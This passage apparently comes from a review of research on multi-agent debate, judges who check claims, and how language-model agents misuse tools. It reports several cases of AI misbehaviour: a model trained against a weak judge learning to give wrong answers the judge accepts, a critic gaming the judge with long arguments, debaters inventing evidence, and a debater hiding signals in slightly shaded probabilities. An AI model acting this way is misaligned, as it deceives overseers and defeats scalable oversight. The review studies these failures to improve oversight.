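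*DART* uses three different vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, as debaters. After they answer a question about a picture, another model compares their answers and picks tools to settle the differences. In one case, one agent described some planes as green while other agents described them as blue, so the model called a tool that reports the colors and markings of objects. Other tools find objects, read text in the image or locate objects relative to each other.

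A scoring model then rates how closely each agent's answer agrees with the tools' results. The agents read all of this along with each other's answers and revise their own answers once. A final model then picks the best answer.

The *DART* experiments include results for all four combinations of tools and discussion on A-OKVQA, a set of picture questions that require everyday knowledge. The scores are in percent, on 1,135 questions:

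| | Without tool results | With tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Without discussion | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| With discussion | 65.7 | 68.9 |

Tool results added about three points with or without discussion, and discussion added about six with or without tool results. The six-point gain is limited evidence for discussion because the top row is a weak baseline. In that row, a final model chose among the agents' first answers and scored 59.4%, while one of the three agents scored 61.3% alone. A vote over five answers from a single model, Ovis2, scored 64.6%. Discussion without tools scored about one point higher than that vote, and the full system scored 4.3 points higher.

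The 62.5% is also hard to interpret. Without the discussion step, only the final model saw the tool results, and the agents had no chance to correct their answers. The 6.4-point gain from adding discussion therefore includes the effect of letting agents read the tool results. A better control would show each agent the tool results but hide the other agents' answers.

The comparison also did not include a strong single agent with tools. The two single-agent tool systems scored 49.9% and 47.5%, well below every vision-language model working without tools. Both systems chose their tools based on the wording of the question, without seeing the image.

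The tools for captions, object attributes and general reasoning were calls to a vision-language model with a special prompt, so they in effect gave another opinion. With only those tools, accuracy was 65.6%, about the same as with no tools. The specialized tools alone raised it to 66.7%, and both kinds together raised it to 68.9%.

Relying on disagreement to trigger tools works poorly when the agents are too alike. Three copies of Ovis2 averaged 0.49 disagreements per question and scored 65.3%, while the three different models averaged 1.32 disagreements. Two more rounds of tool calls and discussion didn't help the mixed group, which scored 68.4% and 68.5%. By then the agents had settled their main disagreements, and the remaining ones were often too minor to matter for the question.

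### Small agents with a manager

Agents can also share tools by dividing up the work. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team in which a manager hands tasks to three helpers, one that searches the web, one that runs Python, and one that reads files. The helpers report to the manager but never talk to each other, so this isn't a debate. The study also tests a single agent with direct access to the same tools, a control that many debate studies lack.

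The team used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and the single agent used either that model or one four times as large. The scores are in percent, with step-by-step reasoning switched on for the manager and the single agents:

| | Assistant tasks (GAIA) | Science (GPQA) | Math (AIME) | Linked facts (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small agent | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| Small team | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
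| Small team without notes | 21.8 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 18.0 |
| One large agent | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |

The small team roughly matched the large agent and beat the small agent by 13 points on science and 15 on math. The team used about 40% fewer tokens than the small agent, so extra computation doesn't explain its higher scores.

Collaboration doesn't explain the math result either. With reasoning switched on, the manager solved the math problems without calling any helper, so it was in effect a single agent. Unlike the other single agent, it had organized notes, including an analysis of the question that it wrote before starting. Without the notes, the math score dropped to 36.7%, below the small agent's 40.0%. Giving the other single agent the same notes would show how much the helpers contributed on the other tasks.

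On tasks where the team needed its helpers, it did only slightly better than the small agent, answering two more questions correctly out of 165 on GAIA and two more out of 200 on MuSiQue. Removing web search lowered the team's score by nearly 10 points on GAIA and 10 on MuSiQue, so web search mattered much more than whether the team or the small agent used it.

Tools could also lower scores. With reasoning switched off, the small model scored 44.9% on the science questions without tools and 39.9% with them. In some cases Żywot and colleagues examined, a wrong search result replaced something the model had known, or an empty result led it to give up on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

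### Results by type of work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of multi-step work with tools. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every system the same tools and instructions. In one kind of team, agents debated over several rounds. In another, a manager assigned tasks and checked the results. In a third, agents worked separately and their outputs were joined at the end.

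These are average success rates in percent on five of the six benchmarks. Some figures for separate agents are rounded because they come from percentage changes:

| | One agent | Separate agents | Debate | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 55 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 56 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 21 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
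| Software issues | 52.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |

Debate raised the success rate by 26 points on financial analysis and lowered it by nearly 24 on crafting. On three other tasks, it changed the rate by about three points, up or down. On the sixth benchmark, which tests command-line work, a single agent scored 34.4%, separate agents 35.0% and the managed team 27.8%.

The financial tasks split easily into parts. One agent can read company filings while another looks for news about regulation and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent working through these in turn tended to cover each one thinly. Most of the gain came without discussion. Separate agents scored about 20 points above the single agent, and debate added roughly six more.

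Crafting is harder to divide among agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A managed team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. The lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so neither job needed its own agent. Messages about these two jobs used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

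The software combined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them or counting which answer was most common, so the column for separate agents doesn't show how a vote would have done. This may be why separate agents did so badly on web research and crafting, and it makes debate look better than it would if compared with a vote.

Debate and the single agent also may not have used the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues report equal budgets of reasoning tokens, but they also report that the single agent achieved nearly three times as much success per token. Overall success rates were almost equal, so the two reports can't refer to the same token counts. Debate also averaged 26 turns per task, compared with about seven for the single agent. Debate's gains of about three points on office tasks and web research may therefore reflect extra computation.

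#### Can a simple rule predict when teams help?

Kim and colleagues propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fits 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the software and command-line benchmarks. It doesn't fit the average for office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and debate still did slightly better.

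The statistical support for the rule is weaker than 260 results would suggest, because they come from only six benchmarks and results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term in their model for the shrinking benefit of extra agents was no longer significant. The term that remained significant shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

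They also argue that tasks with many tools suit teams poorly, because coordination leaves each agent too few tokens to use the tools well. This effect also lost significance under the stricter test. The office tasks had the most tools, 16, yet they were one of the three kinds of work on which debate outscored a single agent. How far a task divides into independent parts seems to matter more than how many tools it needs, though six benchmarks are too few to establish the effect of either.

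### Teams that run fewer tests

Agents in a team may also leave their tools unused because each assumes that checking is someone else's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all of whom could run commands. The manager split each task into eight parts, one for each programmer.

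One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients to reach 95%. That would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so no program could meet both goals.

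Programs written by teams caught fewer cases than programs written by single agents. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points lower with two weaker models. The gap reflects whether a program prioritized catching cases or saving money, and doesn't show that the teams' programs were less accurate in general. A program can catch every case by treating everyone, and the teams' programs generally saved more money.

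How often the agents ran a check is more relevant to grounded debate. Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed missed cases, and tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across all five models, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in cases caught. The researchers didn't control who ran tests, so this doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

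Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap in any of the six versions Srinivasan and colleagues tried. The first three used separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and reviews by the manager. The other three repeated these with instructions to test the effect on the whole system. In every version, a programmer couldn't finish a part until the reviewer approved it. A group chat helped a lot with Mythos Preview and somewhat with Opus 4.7, but made almost no difference with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

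Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the ability to change any file, worked better. This raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the five models, slightly more than the 24-point gap between the ordinary team and a single agent. Adding a document of safety requirements from the manager brought the gain to 32 points. The document alone raised the share by 15 points without leading to more testing, probably because it made the programmers more cautious.

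Testing explained much less on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The same three behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share wasn't statistically significant. Teams rarely noticed the misinformation. On average, an agent in the ordinary team noticed it in the program's output in about 7% of runs, whereas an agent in the sepsis task noticed missed cases in 27% of runs.

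## Experiments with a judge who can check some claims

In a judged debate, the debaters may already know the answer, but a weaker judge has difficulty telling which of them is right. A check therefore helps only if the judge learns its result. Confirming just one quotation or one step of a calculation can be enough if the rest of the argument depends on it.

### Verified quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges a way to check quotations. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge reads three rounds of argument but never sees the story. When a debater quotes a passage, software looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quotation verified or unverified, and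 the judge is told to trust only verified ones.

The baseline was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. These are the judges' accuracies in percent:

| | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The debaters were also GPT-4-Turbo, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between debate formats is more useful. The GPT-4-Turbo judge did best when debaters could only present verified quotations, worse when they could also argue, and worst when they could only argue. The free-text arguments mostly helped the debater defending the wrong answer.

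The check confirms only that the quoted words occur in the story, not that they mean what the debater implies. If one character claims to have seen Martin take the map and later admits to lying, the first statement still counts as verified. Because the software ignores punctuation, a debater could present a character's question as a statement. Khan and colleagues also found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

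The check also does not detect selective quotation. A dishonest consultant can quote the passages that suit its answer and leave out the one that refutes it. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage if it finds it. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer contributed to the error by choosing quotations poorly. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotation.

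*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier experiment on the same kind of task, also suggests that the debaters' use of evidence matters. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. With AI debaters they were right 78% of the time, about the same as the 80% with AI consultants. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as the humans did, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition.

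### Why debate can become uninformative

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a sealed box contains a red ball or a blue one. Alice wins if the judge picks red, and Bob wins if the judge picks blue. Each will argue with equal conviction whatever the box contains, so a sensible judge ignores them both. Since the judge ignores them, neither can gain by arguing differently. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

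Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove that if debaters can say anything without penalty and care only about the verdict, competitive debate always has an equilibrium in which the judge's error rate is R₀, the error rate of an ideal judge who hears no debate. This is the worst equilibrium, and it means that competition alone doesn't guarantee any improvement. The proof doesn't show that debaters will end up there, and Chen and colleagues accept that the debates in Khan's study were informative.

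A verified quotation changes the incentives because a debater can't produce one that isn't in the story. If a passage is more likely to exist when a certain answer is right, the judge has a reason to consider it and the debater who finds it has a reason to show it, so the babbling equilibrium no longer holds. When nothing can be checked, a real judge may do worse than R₀ because it may believe claims that an ideal judge would ignore.

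Chen and colleagues saw something like this when pairs of models debated whether another model's response contained an error. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone. The score, F2, penalizes missed errors more than false alarms. Debaters often invented evidence or made overconfident claims. Chen and colleagues' own protocol, which did better, asks debaters to fill gaps in each other's evidence and checks quotations for an exact match. Because it both changes the debaters' goal and adds a check, its success doesn't show how much the check contributed.

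### Judges that see the whole problem

Khan's debaters could help the judge simply by passing on parts of the hidden story. When the judge already had all the information, the benefit largely disappeared. Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, and on nine of them debate did worse than the best way of prompting a single model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes later work in which debate without hidden information similarly didn't significantly beat asking the weak judge directly.

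Elasky and colleagues found in May 2026 that debate can help a judge who can check some claims, but only under certain conditions. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and the judge saw each problem in full along with the solution and the critic's assessment. The researchers had access to hidden tests and answer keys, but the judge didn't. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its solution with no critic.

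The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, in points. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of summarizing what they had read:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
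|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.) In the last two pairings, the gain disappeared. Those critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must know more than the judge and that the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairings,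 so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's first assessment did as well as judges who read the full debate, and gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The benefit therefore came from having an independent critic.

In these experiments, the judge checks claims through its own reasoning, which isn't external verification. On programming problems, critics sometimes name an input on which they expect the solution to fail. A useful next test would give the judge a small tool for running the program on that input. Comparing the output with what the problem requires could settle the dispute without a full test suite. The tool might help most with judges like gpt-oss-20B, which tended to accept or summarize the critic's account instead of testing it.

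A judge's weaknesses matter more when a model is trained to win its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on math problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an answer checker in place of the judge reached 77.3%, so debate achieved a little under half of the checker's gain over the judge alone.

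The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues note that such limits can also keep a critic from explaining a valid objection properly.

### Judges with nothing to look up

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates about facts without a hidden text or a quotation checker. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about little-known developments in science and technology. In one debate, the question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Judges answered before and after reading the debate. These are their accuracies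 in percent:

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 |
| Human judges | 41.3 | 57.6 |

Only the gains for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and the human judges (p = 0.028) were statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't (p = 0.068), though Sonnet also lost about eight points after hearing a single consultant, and that fall was significant. GPT-5.2's gain was 11 more correct verdicts out of 198. Each claim appeared in two debates, with the arguments in a different order, so the 198 verdicts aren't fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

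The human result is weaker than it looks. The judges gave 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Random guessing between two answers would get half right, so they started below chance and finished only slightly above it. The 95% interval for their final score runs from about 47% to 67%. Judges who heard a single consultant didn't improve, going from 51.25% to 48.75%, but they started ten points higher, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. Even after the debate, the human judges were far less accurate than any of these five models had been before it.

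Prior beliefs strongly affected the model judges. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic, it chose the right claim 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that human judges' biases are also a serious weakness of debate. It suggests having judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before they decide, but this still needs testing.

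Access to a search engine doesn't automatically correct such biases. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, let people research GPT-4's answers online after telling them the model was right most of the time but not always. People became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The study had no debaters to point out which claims to look up. In a separate experiment, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

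### Checking one disputed step

An opponent can make a check far more efficient by choosing where to use it. Suppose Alice adds up 1,000 receipts and writes down the running total after each one. Bob thinks the final sum is wrong and points to line 612, where Alice added a receipt for $95 to a total of $48,210 and wrote $48,350. The judge checks that one addition and rules for Bob. If Alice had instead invented the amount on the receipt, Bob could point to that amount, and the judge could look up that one payment in the bank's records.

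This is called cross-examination, and it works because the final result can be wrong only if at least one entry is wrong. If Alice is honest, Bob has no error to point out. Otherwise, the first false entry either misstates a receipt or doesn't follow from the line before. Alice can't protect herself by making the calculation longer, because Bob still needs to point out only one error.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. They represent a calculation as a network of s simple operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he disputes. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂s bits, and then three more bits, namely the disputed result and its two inputs. The total is

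log₂s + 3.

For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. Making the calculation a thousand times longer adds only ten.

The result extends to very hard problems. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge can do this while reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. But they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. They list as open questions whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power and whether debates between real language models behave this way.

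### When the opponent can't find the error

A debater may know that an opponent's conclusion is wrong without being able to say where the argument fails. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible parts that an equally capable opponent can't find the false part in time.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) restricts the arguments Alice may use. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice counts 66 in favor. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from her 66 exposes her at least a quarter of the time. After ten picks, she escapes at most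 about 5% of the time.

If Alice counts only 50 papers in favor, a single misreported one makes the claim false, and checking one paper at random finds it only 2% of the time. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, so she has to find one that would still hold despite a few mistakes.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, such that Bob can always choose a part to challenge with at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. With two thirds of the papers in favor, ρ is 4. Each part may itself need an argument, so the debate continues through d levels until the judge checks a single claim directly. Bob then catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Repeating the debate 3ρᵈ times raises this to at least 95%. With five levels and a ρ of 4, that takes about 3,100 debates, while checking every part would take 99⁵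 checks, or about 9.5 billion.

No protocol can do much better if debaters know nothing about the judge except its answers. Li and colleagues prove that finding a flaw then takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. They say the earlier method in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers the same problems but guarantees correct results only on average over many questions, whereas theirs works for each question.

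The restriction rules out some honest arguments. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100 because an error in any step invalidates it, so random challenges save no work compared with checking every step. The same applies to a true claim that 50 of 99 papers support. In such cases, Bob has to be able to find the error himself, or the debaters need a stronger tool such as a proof checker.

### Honest debaters can still mislead

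Even when the verdict is right, a debater can influence the judge's other beliefs. Suppose a debate is about whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and it does. The debater on the right side could win with any of several studies, and might choose the ones that also mention a rival company's product recalls. The judge would then reach the correct verdict from true statements, but would also think less of the rival.

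Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyze this in a version of cross-examination where the trusted source gives uncertain answers. The source may be human judgment, search results or the output of another program. In each round, Alice states the probability of a particular outcome for the next step. Bob can stop the debate and dispute her figure, in which case the judge queries the source repeatedly and rules against Alice if her figure is off by at least

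1/(4d), where d = 150K, rounded up.

K measures how strongly small errors in the steps affect the final answer. If K is 1, Alice can be off by almost 1/600 without losing.

Alice could use that margin to pass on information by shading her figures slightly upward to signal one thing and slightly downward to signal another. Each figure reveals very little, but Holland and colleagues show that the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose also comparing Alice's figures with the source across several consecutive rounds, which exposes a persistent bias but gives the judge more work.

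This protocol also requires many samples to check a single disputed step. In the proof, the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples from the source, which is at least 20 million when K is 1. The number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but no human judge could answer that many questions, and even querying a search engine that many times would be expensive.

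## Error analyses of tool use

An agent can reach a wrong answer even when its tool works correctly. Researchers have studied how this happens by reading records of agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Nearly all of these studies cover single agents, mostly solving competition math with Python, so any conclusions drawn from them about debate are inferences.

### Correct calculations of the wrong thing

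*Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to find the first ten-digit prime number in the decimals of π. The model used Python to test whether the first ten decimals, 1415926535, form a prime, then tested the next ten, and continued this way until it reached its length limit. Each test was correct, but the method would have missed the answer because the first such prime, 5926535897, starts at the fourth decimal and spans the first two blocks. A program that scanned the digits in a loop found it.

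Another problem was to calculate 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!). The model had Python work out each factorial and then divide, which caused an error because the result was too large for Python's ordinary division. Canceling 800! by hand first leaves a product that Python can calculate exactly.

To reduce such mismatches, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to write two kinds of solution. One translates the whole problem into a program, and the other reasons in text and uses Python as a calculator. They then trained it to prefer whichever kind a stronger model had picked for each problem. According to the paper's results table, this second step raised the number of problems on which the model wrote code and got the right answer from two to eight out of 30 (6.6% to 26.7%) on the 2024 AIME, a math competition. The introduction reports that accuracy rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, but in the table those are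 the shares of problems on which the model wrote code, whether or not the answer was right.

On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the share of problems where the model wrote code and answered correctly rose from 58.2% to 63.2% after the second step of training. The share where it wrote code at all also rose, from 64.0% to 70.5%. Its accuracy when it wrote code stayed at about 90%, so on this set the training made it use code more often but no more accurately.

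### Calculations in place of arguments

Even when code leads to the right answer, it can crowd out the argument for that answer. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. Each model worked with and without Python. GPT-5 then compared the two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors, looking only at problems with correct final answers. The figures are in percent:

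| | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Solution with code preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

Code raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, and only GPT-4.1-mini became less accurate. But for five of the seven models, the judge preferred the reasoning without code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe this as a consistent deterioration, but the two exceptions are the models whose accuracy improved most. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with code by as wide a margin as it preferred GPT-4.1-mini's without code.

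The models made fewer arithmetic errors with code, but more errors of logic and more unsupported assumptions. In one problem, a model derived the minimum of an expression step by step without code, whereas with code it tried many values and reported the smallest result. Both answers were right, but a numerical search can mislead. For example, a program that tested n² + n + 41 for every whole number n from 0 to 39 would find only primes, even though n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

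The researchers also read 70 solutions and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them. They had picked the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, so this figure doesn't show how common the problem is in general.

A missing derivation could matter more in a debate than for a single agent. Other agents can check a derivation line by line, but a message that reports only the smallest value a program found gives them little to examine. To check that value, they would have to solve the problem themselves or run a better search.

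Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. Accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, and the judge preferred the new solutions to the old ones with code only 52.7% of the time. (The paper presents this as a rise from 45.6%, but that figure comes from a comparison with solutions written without code.)

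The second remedy was to train the model on pairs of solutions with the same result, one with a full derivation and one that relied on code output. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time. Accuracy rose by six problems out of 1,000, to 27.6%. The solutions' rating from a separate model that scores individual steps fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

### Correct outputs that the agent ignores

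Sometimes the program returns the right answer and the agent gives a different one. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a model was asked for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model reasoned its way to 18, got 17 from its program, and answered 18. The correct answer is 17, because the squared distance is u²/4 − 8u + 81, where u = x², and this is smallest at u = 16.

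Xu and colleagues had a language model read more than 32,000 runs. In 40% to 60% of the runs with wrong answers, the agent's reasoning conflicted with the program's output, and the agent followed its own reasoning in over half of these conflicts. For each of four models on each of four datasets, at least 15% of errors came from ignoring a correct output. This share is approximate because the researchers asked the language model whether the program's output was right, but not why the agent had answered differently. Cases where the agent accepted the output but copied it wrongly would therefore count too.

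Their remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has just written. If a program has n tokens, and pᵢ is the highest probability the model gave to any option for token i, the confidence score is

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If C is at least 0.96, software adds a sentence to the agent's reasoning telling it to believe the result. Otherwise, the software adds a suggestion to improve the code or rethink the approach.

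Using a threshold to decide when an agent should believe a tool's output raised average accuracy on five math sets by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, since token use fell by 5% to 11% in the four models for which the paper reports it. Blanket trust doesn't explain it either, because accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the agent believed every output.

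The score measures how sure the model was about what to write, so a program that solves the wrong problem can pass if the model wrote it confidently. A single unlikely token also lowers the score only slightly. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1, C is still about 0.968. That token could be a number the model misread from the question.

If an agent in a debate runs a program that returns 17 but reports only "18", the other agents can't see the discrepancy. Any of them could notice it if the software also shared the program's output. This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues tested agents working alone.

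### Calls that only confirm an answer

An agent may also settle on an answer before it runs any code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote its answer before calling Python in 81% of its runs on MATH500. These runs cost 1.77 times as much as the others.

Su and colleagues count cost in units of reading one token:

cost = Σᵢ (Rᵢ + γLᵢWᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the number of tokens the model reads at the start of turn i, Lᵢ is the length of the text so far and Wᵢ is the number of tokens it writes. For this model, γ is 0.00163. After 10,000 tokens of text, writing one more therefore costs as much as reading about 16. A call made after long reasoning is expensive because the model may have to process all the earlier text again once the tool returns its result.

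In one example, Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery draws four. She wins a prize if at least two match and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, correctly counted 90 + 24 + 1 = 115 winning draws, got 1/115, rechecked its arithmetic, and then wrote a program to verify the counts.

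That program used the same formulas as the written solution, so it could have caught an arithmetic error but not a misreading of the question. A better check would have listed all 210 possible draws and counted the winning ones.

Su and colleagues don't report how often a confirming call changed the answer, so the 81% doesn't show that these calls were useless. The MATH500 prompt may also have required some of them, since the prompt for another benchmark in the study requires agents to verify all calculations with Python before answering.

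In a debate, an agent that says "I confirmed this with code" could persuade other agents even if the code only repeats its original reasoning. The other agents would have to see the program to judge how strong the confirmation is.

### Repeated failed calls

When a program crashes, agents tend to fix it within a few attempts or not at all. In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied runs of Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME. Runs that ended in a right answer averaged 2.0 failed tool calls, and runs that ended in a wrong one averaged 14.6. The medians were much closer, at 1 and 4, because some runs got stuck and pulled up the average. In one case, the model kept trying until it reached the turn limit and never gave an answer.

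Hard problems could cause both failed calls and wrong answers, so these averages don't prove that failed calls do harm. An experiment that changes how the same model handles errors is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues added three rules one at a time, with these accuracies in percent:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.1 | 51.9 | 31.0 |
| Delete failed attempts after a fix | 64.5 | 52.9 | 31.9 |
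| Also start over after three failures in a row | 69.6 | 58.8 | 35.5 |
| Also reason without tools if restarts fail | 72.7 | 60.9 | 35.4 |

Most of the gain came from starting over and from setting the tool aside. With all three rules, the average number of tool calls on the 2024 AIME fell from 7.7 to 4.2, so the improvement didn't come from making more attempts. Larger models gained less: Qwen3-14B, for example, rose from 71.7% to 76.0%.

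The rules respond only to error messages. A program that runs without an error but computes the wrong thing, like the search through the digits of π, doesn't trigger them.

Some agents can't call a working tool because its format is unfamiliar. In tests by Su and colleagues, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 4.8% on a set of factual questions, while another model scored 92.9% with the same tools. Tongyi DeepResearch had learned to use a tool named "search", but the one in the tests was named "google_search_tool". Its calls also failed when it sent a single query instead of the expected list, and every one of its runs contained a formatting error. Researchers who put different models in one debate should check that each can call the tools before comparing results.

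Debate might spread the harm from an agent's failed tool calls if the software copies that agent's whole record into the other agents' prompts. Sharing only the last successful call might avoid this, but researchers would need to keep the omitted attempts elsewhere to understand errors later.

### Checks that never happened

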